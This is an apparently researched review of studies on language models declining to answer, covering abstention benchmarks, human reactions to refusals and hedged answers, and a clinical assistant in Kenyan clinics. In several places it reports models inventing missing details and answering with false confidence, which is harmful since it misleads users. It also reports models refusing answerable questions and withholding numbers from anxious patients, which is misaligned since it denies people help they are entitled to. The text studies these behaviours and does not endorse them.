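A model that can't answer fully can give a partial answer instead of just saying "I don't know". If the assistant has found the cover clause but no exclusions, it could tell the officer that the policy covers escaping water but that it hasn't been able to check for exclusions. CLADE suggests giving a broader category when the document doesn't support a more specific answer. In one of its cases, the evidence supported only a category, but all five models named a specific kind of bacterial pneumonia, some with complete confidence.

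Sometimes the documents answer only part of a question. For example, the officer might ask whether the policy covers the ceiling and when the claim must reach the insurer, but the documents might answer only one of these. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on such questions, where they should answer one part and decline the other. Most tests give the whole reply one score, so they don't distinguish an assistant that answers only the part it can from one that also invents the rest.

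At other times, the user can supply the missing information. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a person asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, so the useful reply is to ask for it. *EARS* (2026) describes a training method, Abstain-R1, that rewards a model both for declining an incomplete request and for asking a suitable follow-up question. Asking the officer a question can establish which edition of the policy applies, but it can't recover a clause that the retriever missed.

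The system can also pass the question to another model or to a person. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their models in order, from most to least cautious, and each one either answered the question or passed it to the next. On the mathematics problems, the full sequence got 90.0% right after consulting an average of 1.58 models, but it got the other 10.0% wrong because the last model always guessed. Without that model, the sequence got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, which is close to what the λ = 1 model achieved alone. Passing questions to a model that never declines brings back most of the errors that the cautious models had avoided. Passing them to an experienced colleague could work better, since the colleague may have knowledge that the models lack.

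### Unanswerable questions and flawed evidence

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025, covers more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. No model reliably declined to answer across the collection. Increasing model size hardly helped, since Llama 3.1 declined about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

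Two models trained to reason at length were on average 24% worse at declining to answer than the ordinary models they were built from. They were worse even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had improved accuracy. The researchers had expected reasoning models to be better at noticing missing information. In their reasoning text, the models often expressed doubt or made up the missing detail before giving a definite answer.

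Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward makes reasoning models worse at declining to answer, because these models learn from questions that all have a checkable answer. The later success of Arora and colleagues on the same benchmark supports this, since they also used reinforcement learning but rewarded declining. The amount of reasoning may matter as well. Giving one model more room to reason raised its accuracy but left its ability to decline the same or worse, though results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) names a possible remedy in its title.

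RefusalBench is closer to a RAG system's task because every question comes with documents. Muhamed and colleagues took questions that leading models could answer and had other models add flaws to the question or the documents, such as two different revenue figures for the same company. A model should still answer if the flaw is subtle, but should decline and give the right reason if it is more serious.

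With one document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined to answer for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4%. The models identified missing information most often and had the most trouble with evidence at the wrong level of detail, as when a question asks for a city's average income and the text gives two people's salaries.

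These scores understate how often models decline when they should, because a refusal for the wrong reason earns no credit. In the clearest case, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the time with a single document, but it gave the right reason for little more than half of its refusals. It also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. Those questions contained deliberate minor flaws, so GPT-4o would probably decline clean questions less often. Models that missed fewer flaws tended to decline more answerable questions, the same trade-off as in the commercial products.

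### Medical questions with an "I don't know" option

Neither benchmark examines whether the wording of the option matters. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CLEAR* on 17 models, using three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced the right answer with a way of declining, so every medical option was wrong. On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2 chose this option about half the time when it read "None of the above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", and 20% when it read "I need assistance". With three wrong answers and one way to decline, picking at random would give 25%.

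In a further test, the models' options included "None of the above", which was correct, and "I don't know". They chose "I don't know" for only 5% to 9% of questions on average, depending on the question set, and a wrong medical answer for 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also report that adding "I don't know" made some models choose wrong answers more often. The evidence is weak for GPT-5.2, whose wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the difficult cases but fell by 2 points on exam questions, with 400 questions in each set. When it reasoned step by step first, its wrong answers fell on the difficult cases and rose on the exam questions. Wrong answers rose much more for some of the smaller models, by 10% to 30% when they reasoned first.

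The study's claim that larger models are less humble also needs care, because it rests on the gap between a model's accuracy when the right answer is present and its rate of declining when that answer is absent. If a larger model answers more medical questions correctly but declines as often as a smaller one, the gap widens even though the larger model is no less cautious. The firmer result is that larger models' rate of declining didn't rise as much as their accuracy.

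The multiple-choice format may also discourage declining, because exam questions nearly always have a right answer among the options. A doctor who asks a chatbot a question gets a paragraph, which can include doubts and alternatives. CLEAR is useful mainly as a warning about wording. An operator who changes the declining phrase from "the documents do not say" to "I need help" should test the assistant again.

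### Models of late 2026

*DeclineCraft* (October 2026) tested how retrieval affects how often models decline to answer, using unanswerable questions about pages newer than the models' training data. The table shows the share of these questions that each model correctly declined, and the last column shows how its answer accuracy changed with repeated searching.

| Model | No retrieval | One search | Repeated searches | Answer accuracy, one search → repeated |
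|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 73.9% → 76.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 56.8% → 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 6.7% | 73.7% | 62.0% | 69.7% → 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 76.2% → 76.4% |

A single search made all four models much better at declining to answer. Joren and colleagues had reported the opposite, but from a less reliable comparison. Repeated searches undid some of the improvement and added little accuracy, as in the earlier work on over-searching. GPT-5 mini's rate of correct declining fell by 17.6 points, while its accuracy rose by 3.

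Reasoning lowered the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined after one search by 14 points, as AbstentionBench's results would lead one to expect. But it also raised the model's accuracy by 13 points and the share of answerable questions it attempted from 78.7% to 96.0%, so many users would prefer the reasoning version despite its extra errors.

Gemini 3 Flash correctly declined 71.3% of the unanswerable questions in this test, but the Gemini system built on the same model answered 53 of 54 canary questions in the comparison of commercial products. The two tests used different questions, instructions and retrieval software, so how often a model declines in one system is weak evidence of how often it will decline in another.

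Without retrieval, most of the model families in DeclineCraft responded to unanswerable questions with a denial of the premise more often than with "I don't know". Such a denial can be worse than a guess, because an officer who is told that an exclusion doesn't exist will probably stop looking for it.

The newest models answer factual questions without documents far better than earlier ones did. The *AA-Omniscience* ranking, run by the company Artificial Analysis, uses an index from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. A model that gives equal numbers of each scores zero. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the index in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only two others scored above zero. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67, with 79% of its answers right.

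If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 got about 12% wrong and declined about 9%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 43 with 67% right in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, which implies about 24% wrong and 9% declined. Fable 5.2 therefore improved by answering more questions correctly, while declining about as often. Of the questions it didn't get right, it still gave wrong answers to more than half instead of declining.

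That earlier ranking also shows why an operator shouldn't choose a model by its rate of wrong answers alone. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

### When "unknown" doesn't mean ignorance

All these tests assume that a model declines because it lacks the answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, which first appeared in July 2025 and now covers models from 2026. They gave three commercial models sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of questions that had a definite answer, and accuracy fell by an average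 of 19.8 percentage points.

The researchers then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that could answer about a third of the questions and guessed the rest at random would get the same score, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. When asked why they had declined, the models nearly always answered that the question was unanswerable.

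Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model explained that it used the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that models may be imitating the form of an abstention. But the replies also suggest that the models understood the purpose of a third option. They chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer, so the choice was still informative.

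Removing the "unknown" option may also have given the models a hint. In these logic problems, "unknown" is a legitimate answer, meaning that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Without that option, a model can infer that a proof or disproof exists and look harder for it. This hint may account for some of the 66%, but probably not all of it, because in about 40% of the cases the model's reasoning had already reached the right conclusion before it answered "Unknown".

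Declining may still have been sensible. A model with a 66% chance of being right should decline if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. But an "Unknown" doesn't prove that the model, or the document, lacks the answer. The effect was small on ordinary multiple-choice questions and in the largest open models tested, so an insurer should worry most if its assistant is a small model that answers "covered", "not covered" or "unknown".

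Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on how the user sounds. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) posed as patients and asked four chatbots what words such as "rare" and "common" meant as probabilities. They counted a reply without a number as an abstention, even if it gave other advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number in 30.9% of its replies, Grok 2.0 in 76.1%, Gemini 2.0 in 93.0% and ChatGPT-4o in 93.5%.

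The odds of getting no number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe, and 4.63 times as high when the patient sounded anxious. Claude gave no number in 42.8% of replies to anxious questions and, by implication, about 19% of replies to calm ones. More caution about a severe condition is defensible, because a wrong number could do more harm. But an anxious tone doesn't change the information the chatbot has about the word "rare". Jackson and colleagues also point out that anxious people are among those most likely to look for health information online.

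When the researchers required numbers, the chatbots supplied figures they had previously withheld. For "common", the averages ranged from 16.5% to 65.5%, while European Commission guidance on side effects uses the word for 1% to 10%. A patient who relied on the chatbots' numbers would have greatly overestimated the risk.

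## What people do when the assistant declines

When the assistant replies that it can't tell whether the policy covers the burst geyser, the claims officer still has to decide the claim. The cost model described earlier depends on how often she gets such decisions wrong. The error rate of officers working without an assistant is a good estimate of this only if reading "I don't know" doesn't change how they decide.

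Evaluations of systems that decline usually assume that people decide the same way after a model declines as they would on their own. Researchers collect people's decisions and a model's predictions separately, then calculate how well the pair would do if the model passed its doubtful cases to the person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* and found that it doesn't fully hold.

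### Clinicians and hidden predictions

The 259 clinicians came from nine US states, and nearly all practised hospital medicine. Their task was to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, each with its own treatment, so every case calls for three separate decisions.

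Each clinician judged nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI as a baseline. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 used a version that hid scores likely to mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses, which no live system has, to decide which predictions to hide. They hid 28 of the model's 135 predictions. Only about a tenth of the hidden predictions were right, compared with 91% of the 107 that stayed visible. This near-ideal rule lets the study measure how people react to a hidden prediction separately from the effect of mistakes about what to hide. A real system would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

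The results below cover only the decisions where the rule would hide the prediction. Unnecessary treatments are shown as a percentage of decisions about patients without the condition, and missed treatments as a percentage of decisions about patients with it.

| Setting | Correct decisions | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
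| Misleading predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Misleading predictions led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatments and miss more necessary ones. Hiding those predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the baseline, but missed treatments stayed as common as when clinicians saw the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that for respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

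The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Someone who looked only at accuracy could therefore have concluded that deferring was harmless. The benefit of hiding predictions is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because the reported tests compare each AI setting with the baseline, not with the other AI settings. The baseline cases always came first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones. But tiredness would explain the result only if it increased missed treatments without increasing unnecessary ones, which seems unlikely.

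How much it helps to hide misleading predictions depends on how harmful a missed treatment is compared with an unnecessary one. If each counts as one unit of harm, then over 100 decisions, half of them about patients who have the condition, the total harm is 35.5 units with no AI, 48 with misleading predictions shown and 41.5 with them hidden. Hiding them removes about half of the harm they add. If a missed treatment counts as three units, the totals are 66.5, 89 and 83.5, and hiding the predictions removes only about a quarter of the added harm.

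### Why a gap can look like a "no"

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The researchers had tried to prevent this by having everyone in the group confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but a person can confirm that and still later read a missing prediction as a "no". The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure may think mainly of pneumonia. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

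Either explanation would be a problem for the partial answers recommended earlier. Suppose the assistant tells the officer that the policy covers escaping water and adds that it couldn't check the exclusions. Much like the clinicians, she then has one finding and one gap, and if she reacts as they did, she will too often decide as though no exclusion applies. The assistant could instead start by saying that it couldn't check the exclusions, or hold back the finding about cover until it has found them. These experiments didn't compare such versions, so an insurer would have to test them.

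Experience with AI may reduce the effect. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had used one, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its baseline of 61%. The study was too small to test this difference formally, and the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. But the share of physicians is unlikely to explain the result, because missed treatments rose about as much among physicians (11 percentage points) as among physician assistants and nurse practitioners (10 points). If experience helped, the effect might fade as officers get used to an assistant that declines, but the study didn't follow anyone over time.

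### A deferral message that helped

In an earlier experiment, a deferral message made people more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. This can be hard because the animal may be a speck on the horizon. The model would have passed all 80 photographs to a person, and the researchers chose them so that it was right about half of them.

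Participants saw each photograph with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy on average. When a wrong prediction appeared without the note, accuracy fell to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. Bondi and colleagues explain that the model tended to get wrong the same photographs that people found difficult. When the model was right, most participants would have been right anyway, so its prediction added little. When it was wrong, many were unsure, and people followed the model more when they were unsure. An insurer could see the same pattern if its officers also find the questions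 its assistant gets wrong hard, because they would then rely on the assistant most when it is least reliable.

Bondi and colleagues think the note helped because it warned participants that a photograph was difficult, so they concentrated harder, but the researchers didn't measure effort. Clinicians in the other study also seem to have noticed the warning, since their average difficulty rating on a four-point scale rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 when the model deferred. Yet they missed more treatments, so a sense of difficulty isn't enough to improve decisions.

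A more likely reason for the different results is what appeared alongside the message. Each photograph needed one yes-or-no decision, and the note appeared alone, whereas the clinicians saw a deferral next to the model's scores for other conditions. But the studies differ in many other ways, including the participants' training and the comparison each study used. The photographs without a message aren't a true no-AI baseline, because they appeared in a session full of AI messages. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific result will hold for other data or uses.

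Both experiments used models that output a fixed prediction, not chat assistants. A user who gets "I don't know" from a chatbot can ask why, reword the question or argue. An insurer therefore can't tell from either study whether a refusal in a conversation would have a good or bad effect, or how large it would be.

### How declining affects later advice

A refusal may also change how people treat later answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues had people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

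One group received advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option. They analysed 455 people, after excluding those who failed checks of their attention or their understanding of how the adviser worked.

| Participants | Switched, after advice every time | Switched, after some advice withheld |
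|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding some advice made self-rated experts more willing to accept the rest. Other people tended to become less willing. Their drop wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was. People's reactions depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy on the first attempt didn't predict how they reacted.

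The gaps in the advice seem to have kept experts from accepting it less often as the session went on. When advice came with every decision, experts whose first choice was wrong accepted it 56.7% of the time early in the session and 41.4% later. When the adviser skipped some decisions, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. These figures come from only 182 decisions, so they are rough.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Experts who had received less advice rated the burden of dealing with it at 2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for experts who had received advice every time, while other people's ratings didn't change. The explanation is plausible, since a confident person has to weigh every recommendation against their own view. But in the researchers' analysis, reduced burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, which was about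 15 points, so most of the effect is still unexplained.

Experts in the comparison group may have become less receptive because of needless corrections rather than the amount of advice. When the other group got no advice, this group got a recommendation to switch options, even if their first choice was already good. The researchers checked this explanation and found that experts who had met more disagreement didn't accept less advice later. With 115 experts in total, though, the check could have missed a moderate effect.

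All the advice in this experiment was correct, and the researchers withheld it at random, so the study doesn't test whether declining prevents errors. Accepting more advice couldn't do harm in the experiment, but it could with a real assistant, which is sometimes wrong. If experts' acceptance of wrong answers rose by the same proportion, they would accept about 40% more of them (53.3/38.2 ≈ 1.4). An experienced officer who has seen the assistant decline a few times might check its next answer less carefully. That would be reasonable if the assistant declined the questions it was likely to get wrong, but not if it declined at random.

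### Satisfaction with refusals

People might also take an occasional refusal as evidence that the assistant answers only when it is sure. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, looked for this in an experiment with 599 US adults. Each participant rated replies to 18 general questions on topics such as health, law and finance. One group saw no refusals. In the other groups, two or four of the replies were refusals, with or without a reason. In every group, half of the replies that weren't refusals were true and the other half were false.

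Participants didn't rate a system's answers as more accurate or more confident when it sometimes refused. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically see caution as good judgement. But participants were right not to rate the answers higher in this experiment, because half of them were false whether or not the system refused. The result shows that refusals alone don't raise trust in the other answers, but not whether people would notice if refusals had removed errors.

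On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their satisfaction with an unexplained refusal at about 1.2. They rated false answers as less accurate and less satisfying than true ones, but still roughly a point and a half more satisfying than refusals. Developers who train models on users' ratings could therefore reward guessing.

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. Some refusals added that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information, and a RAG assistant could often truthfully say the same. With two refusals in 18 replies, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. An insurer whose assistant declines one question in five therefore can't count on better wording to make up for the refusals.

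People disliked individual refusals, but every group gave the system as a whole similar ratings. The exception was people who scored high on a short questionnaire about their need for definite answers. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the users who object most to refusals may be among those most easily misled by wrong answers. An operator who made the assistant less cautious in response to their complaints could harm them.

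These ratings measure what people like, not what they do. The participants hadn't chosen the questions and didn't have to act on the answers, so a false answer had no consequences for them. An officer who has had to reopen a claim because of a wrong answer might rate refusals higher.

### When a wrong answer replaces a person's own doubt

The value of withholding an answer depends partly on what a wrong answer would do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

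In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank for 36% of the questions. With AI available, they did so for 6%. In a repeat of the experiment with answers recorded in advance, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The fourth experiment, with 843 people, also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the other two columns.

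| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People with AI answered questions they would otherwise have left blank, but they also got a smaller share of all questions right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. Access to AI raised their coverage from 68% to 98% and cut their selective accuracy from about 41% to 11%. It also made them much more confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence, people given no payment rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

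Payment made people a little more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But those with AI still lost an average of 6 cents per question, though they would have lost nothing by declining every question. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of questions that unpaid participants declined fell from 35% to 1%. An assistant that answers by default can therefore make an officer less likely to decline a question, even if the officer never meant to consult it.

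Participants may have been delegating the questions sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been, because the advice was so often wrong. Participants had only their own shaky memories to check the answers against, and the newer models that the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. Someone who had learned from such models to trust fluent answers could have been following a reasonable rule in a situation designed to make it fail. The harm is the same either way, but the remedy might differ. If people trust AI because it is usually right, they need a warning about the particular questions on which it isn't.

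These results support withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. An officer who isn't sure about exclusions might check the policy, but a confident answer from the assistant can remove her doubt. Withholding the answer at least leaves her with that reason to check.

However, nobody in these experiments saw an assistant decline. The experiments compared using an AI with having none, and the study of clinicians shows that a refusal can have a different effect from having no AI. A person who learns that even the AI has no answer might decline more readily, or might guess because they have no better option. The experiments also don't show what happens when the AI is usually right. The commercial products tested in August 2026 were right at least 97% of the time when they answered, and with advice that good, people who decline less often would mostly be better off.

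### Hedged answers

An assistant can also answer while expressing doubt. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* and related work suggest that this could help people decide how much to rely on the answer.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) starts from the fact that readers interpret plain statements as confident. An assistant that writes "the policy covers the damage" therefore conveys confidence, whether or not it has grounds for it.

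The exact wording of an answer's opening phrase strongly affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for several phrases.

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People ignore nearly all answers that open with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", so the phrase has almost the same effect as a refusal. If 60% of those answers were right, people would still ignore nearly all the right ones. Among the confident phrases, "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean much the same, yet reliance on them differed by 32 points. The percentages come in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so part of that gap could be chance. Even so, an operator can't assume that readers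 will read a phrase as the probability its author intended.

Expressing doubt in the first person may also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal version that mentioned "an uncertainty".

One experiment tested visual signals of uncertainty. The 192 participants saw eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the more uncertain words. Participants could search the web and open links to check the answers.

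Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't change agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. People shown scores for each step also did less outside checking, as if someone had already checked the answer. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard. They also didn't choose the answers based on how good the uncertainty scores were. Models are often overconfident when wrong, so the displays may have given little warning of the errors.

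Better scores can help at least a little. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. People who saw the AI's prediction with a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, though the difference was barely significant. In a second experiment with 600 people, how the researchers drew the estimate made no measurable difference.

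These estimates were good partly because Marusich and colleagues checked them against the right answers. The researchers who hid misleading predictions from clinicians also had the right answers, but a live assistant doesn't. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which an officer may not find out for months. Even with the estimates, only 7 of 148 people did better than the AI's own predictions, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only the predictions.

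For an insurer, the main obstacle to useful hedging is probably that a model can miss an exclusion and then give a confident answer when it should give a tentative one. A fixed reminder to check the exclusions wouldn't depend on the model's confidence, but officers may stop reading a sentence that appears under every answer.

### Where people go after a refusal

None of these experiments tracked whether people looked elsewhere after the assistant declined to answer. The study of medical questions recorded participants' web searches and the links they opened, but its AI always answered. Participants in the finance study who got no advice could only keep or change their choice. Nahar and colleagues list later behaviour as a question for future work.

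An officer's next step after a refusal could matter more than the refusal's wording. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers are wrong 5% of the time when they open the policy, 30% when they guess and 40% when they ask a general chatbot that has never seen the policy. If they open the policy after 60% of refusals, guess after 25% and ask the chatbot after 15%, their error rate is 16.5%. If they open the policy after only 30% and ask the chatbot after 45%, the rate rises to 27%. A refusal that links to the policy might lead more officers to open it instead of asking the chatbot.

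An insurer can measure this with claims whose correct outcome it knows. It could give some officers no assistant and others an assistant that declines, then record which sources they open and what they decide. It should count wrongly paid and wrongly refused claims separately, since overall accuracy can stay the same while errors shift from one kind to the other. It would need about 300 decisions of the relevant kind in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one among clinicians, from 31% to 42%. It would need more if each officer makes many of those decisions.

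## Harm and caution in deployed assistants

The following studies show how often people act on wrong answers in clinics and law offices, and what people would lose if an assistant gave them fewer answers. They don't establish whether declining reduces harm in practice, because none of them followed one group of people given an assistant that declines and another given one that always answers.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

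Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians. By mid-2024 the clinics' medical records software included an assistant. When an officer pressed a button, the software sent a fixed prompt and the visit's anonymised data to GPT-4o and displayed the reply. It didn't search any documents, so failed retrieval can't explain the assistant's errors.

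Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024.

| What the reviewers found | Visits |
|---|---|
| The officer's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 (37%) |
| That concern was severe or life-threatening | 137 (9%) |
| The assistant gave actively harmful advice | 115 (7.8%) |
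| Harmful advice reached the final notes, in full or in part | 67 (4.6%) |
| The assistant removed or reduced an existing risk | 118 (8.0%) |

Officers fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 visits and partly adopted it in 42. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by it, so these 67 cases are risks, not injuries. The paper's abstract describes the 118 risks in the last row as fully removed, but its results table includes partial improvements in that figure.

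If the assistant had stayed silent in a random tenth of these visits, about seven harmful recommendations would have stayed out of the final notes, but patients would have lost about 12 improvements. That is a net loss if a harmful recommendation and an improvement count equally. Staying silent would have helped only if the assistant could pick out the visits in which its advice was bad. In practice, it gave management advice in all but nine of the 1,469 visits.

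The bad advice would have been hard to pick out. The reviewers found hallucinations, meaning invented or clinically inaccurate content, in only 50 replies, so at least 65 of the 115 harmful replies contained none. In one of the 50, the assistant read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the officer meant "fair general condition". The reviewers also judged that 1,455 replies followed local guidelines entirely or mostly, which must include at least 101 of the harmful ones. Letting the assistant retrieve those guidelines might therefore have prevented few of these errors, although a reply of several paragraphs can mostly follow a guideline and still recommend the wrong drug.

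Thirty-seven of the replies were harmful because the assistant failed to mention a serious alternative diagnosis, which a refusal would also have left out. Refusing would also have deprived patients of some useful findings. For example, one officer had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only a runny nose. The assistant pointed out signs of anaemia in her blood results, which the officer then added to the notes.

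### The randomised trial

The same team then tested whether the assistant changed patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), they randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the assistant and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. By then the assistant gave its advice automatically while officers wrote their notes.

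Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the assistant and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the assistant, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

The two results can point in different directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the first clinic for other reasons, the raw comparison would make the assistant look worse than it was. The interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

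In a review of 2,000 visits, officers who had the assistant were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the assistant. But such events are rare in primary care, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

The trial compared having the assistant with not having it, so it measured the combined effect of all its advice. Patients might have done better with a more cautious version if it had withheld the worst advice, or worse if it had withheld good warnings.

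Some evidence on lost warnings comes from 1,000 "red alerts", the assistant's warnings that something in the officer's notes looked wrong or dangerous. An expert panel rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

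Most of those 716 must have involved officers who didn't fully follow good advice. Even if the 716 include all 195 alerts that officers followed fully and all 82 that the panel didn't rate as safe, 439 remain. Patients can therefore fail to benefit from useful advice even when the assistant gives it. Withholding an alert does no harm if the officer would have ignored it, so the harm of declining to answer depends on how people use the answers they get.

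### Legal research tools

Lawyers use assistants that do retrieve documents, so the errors these tools make are closer to the insurer's. In *Hallucination-Free?*, published in a journal in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. According to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in other research.

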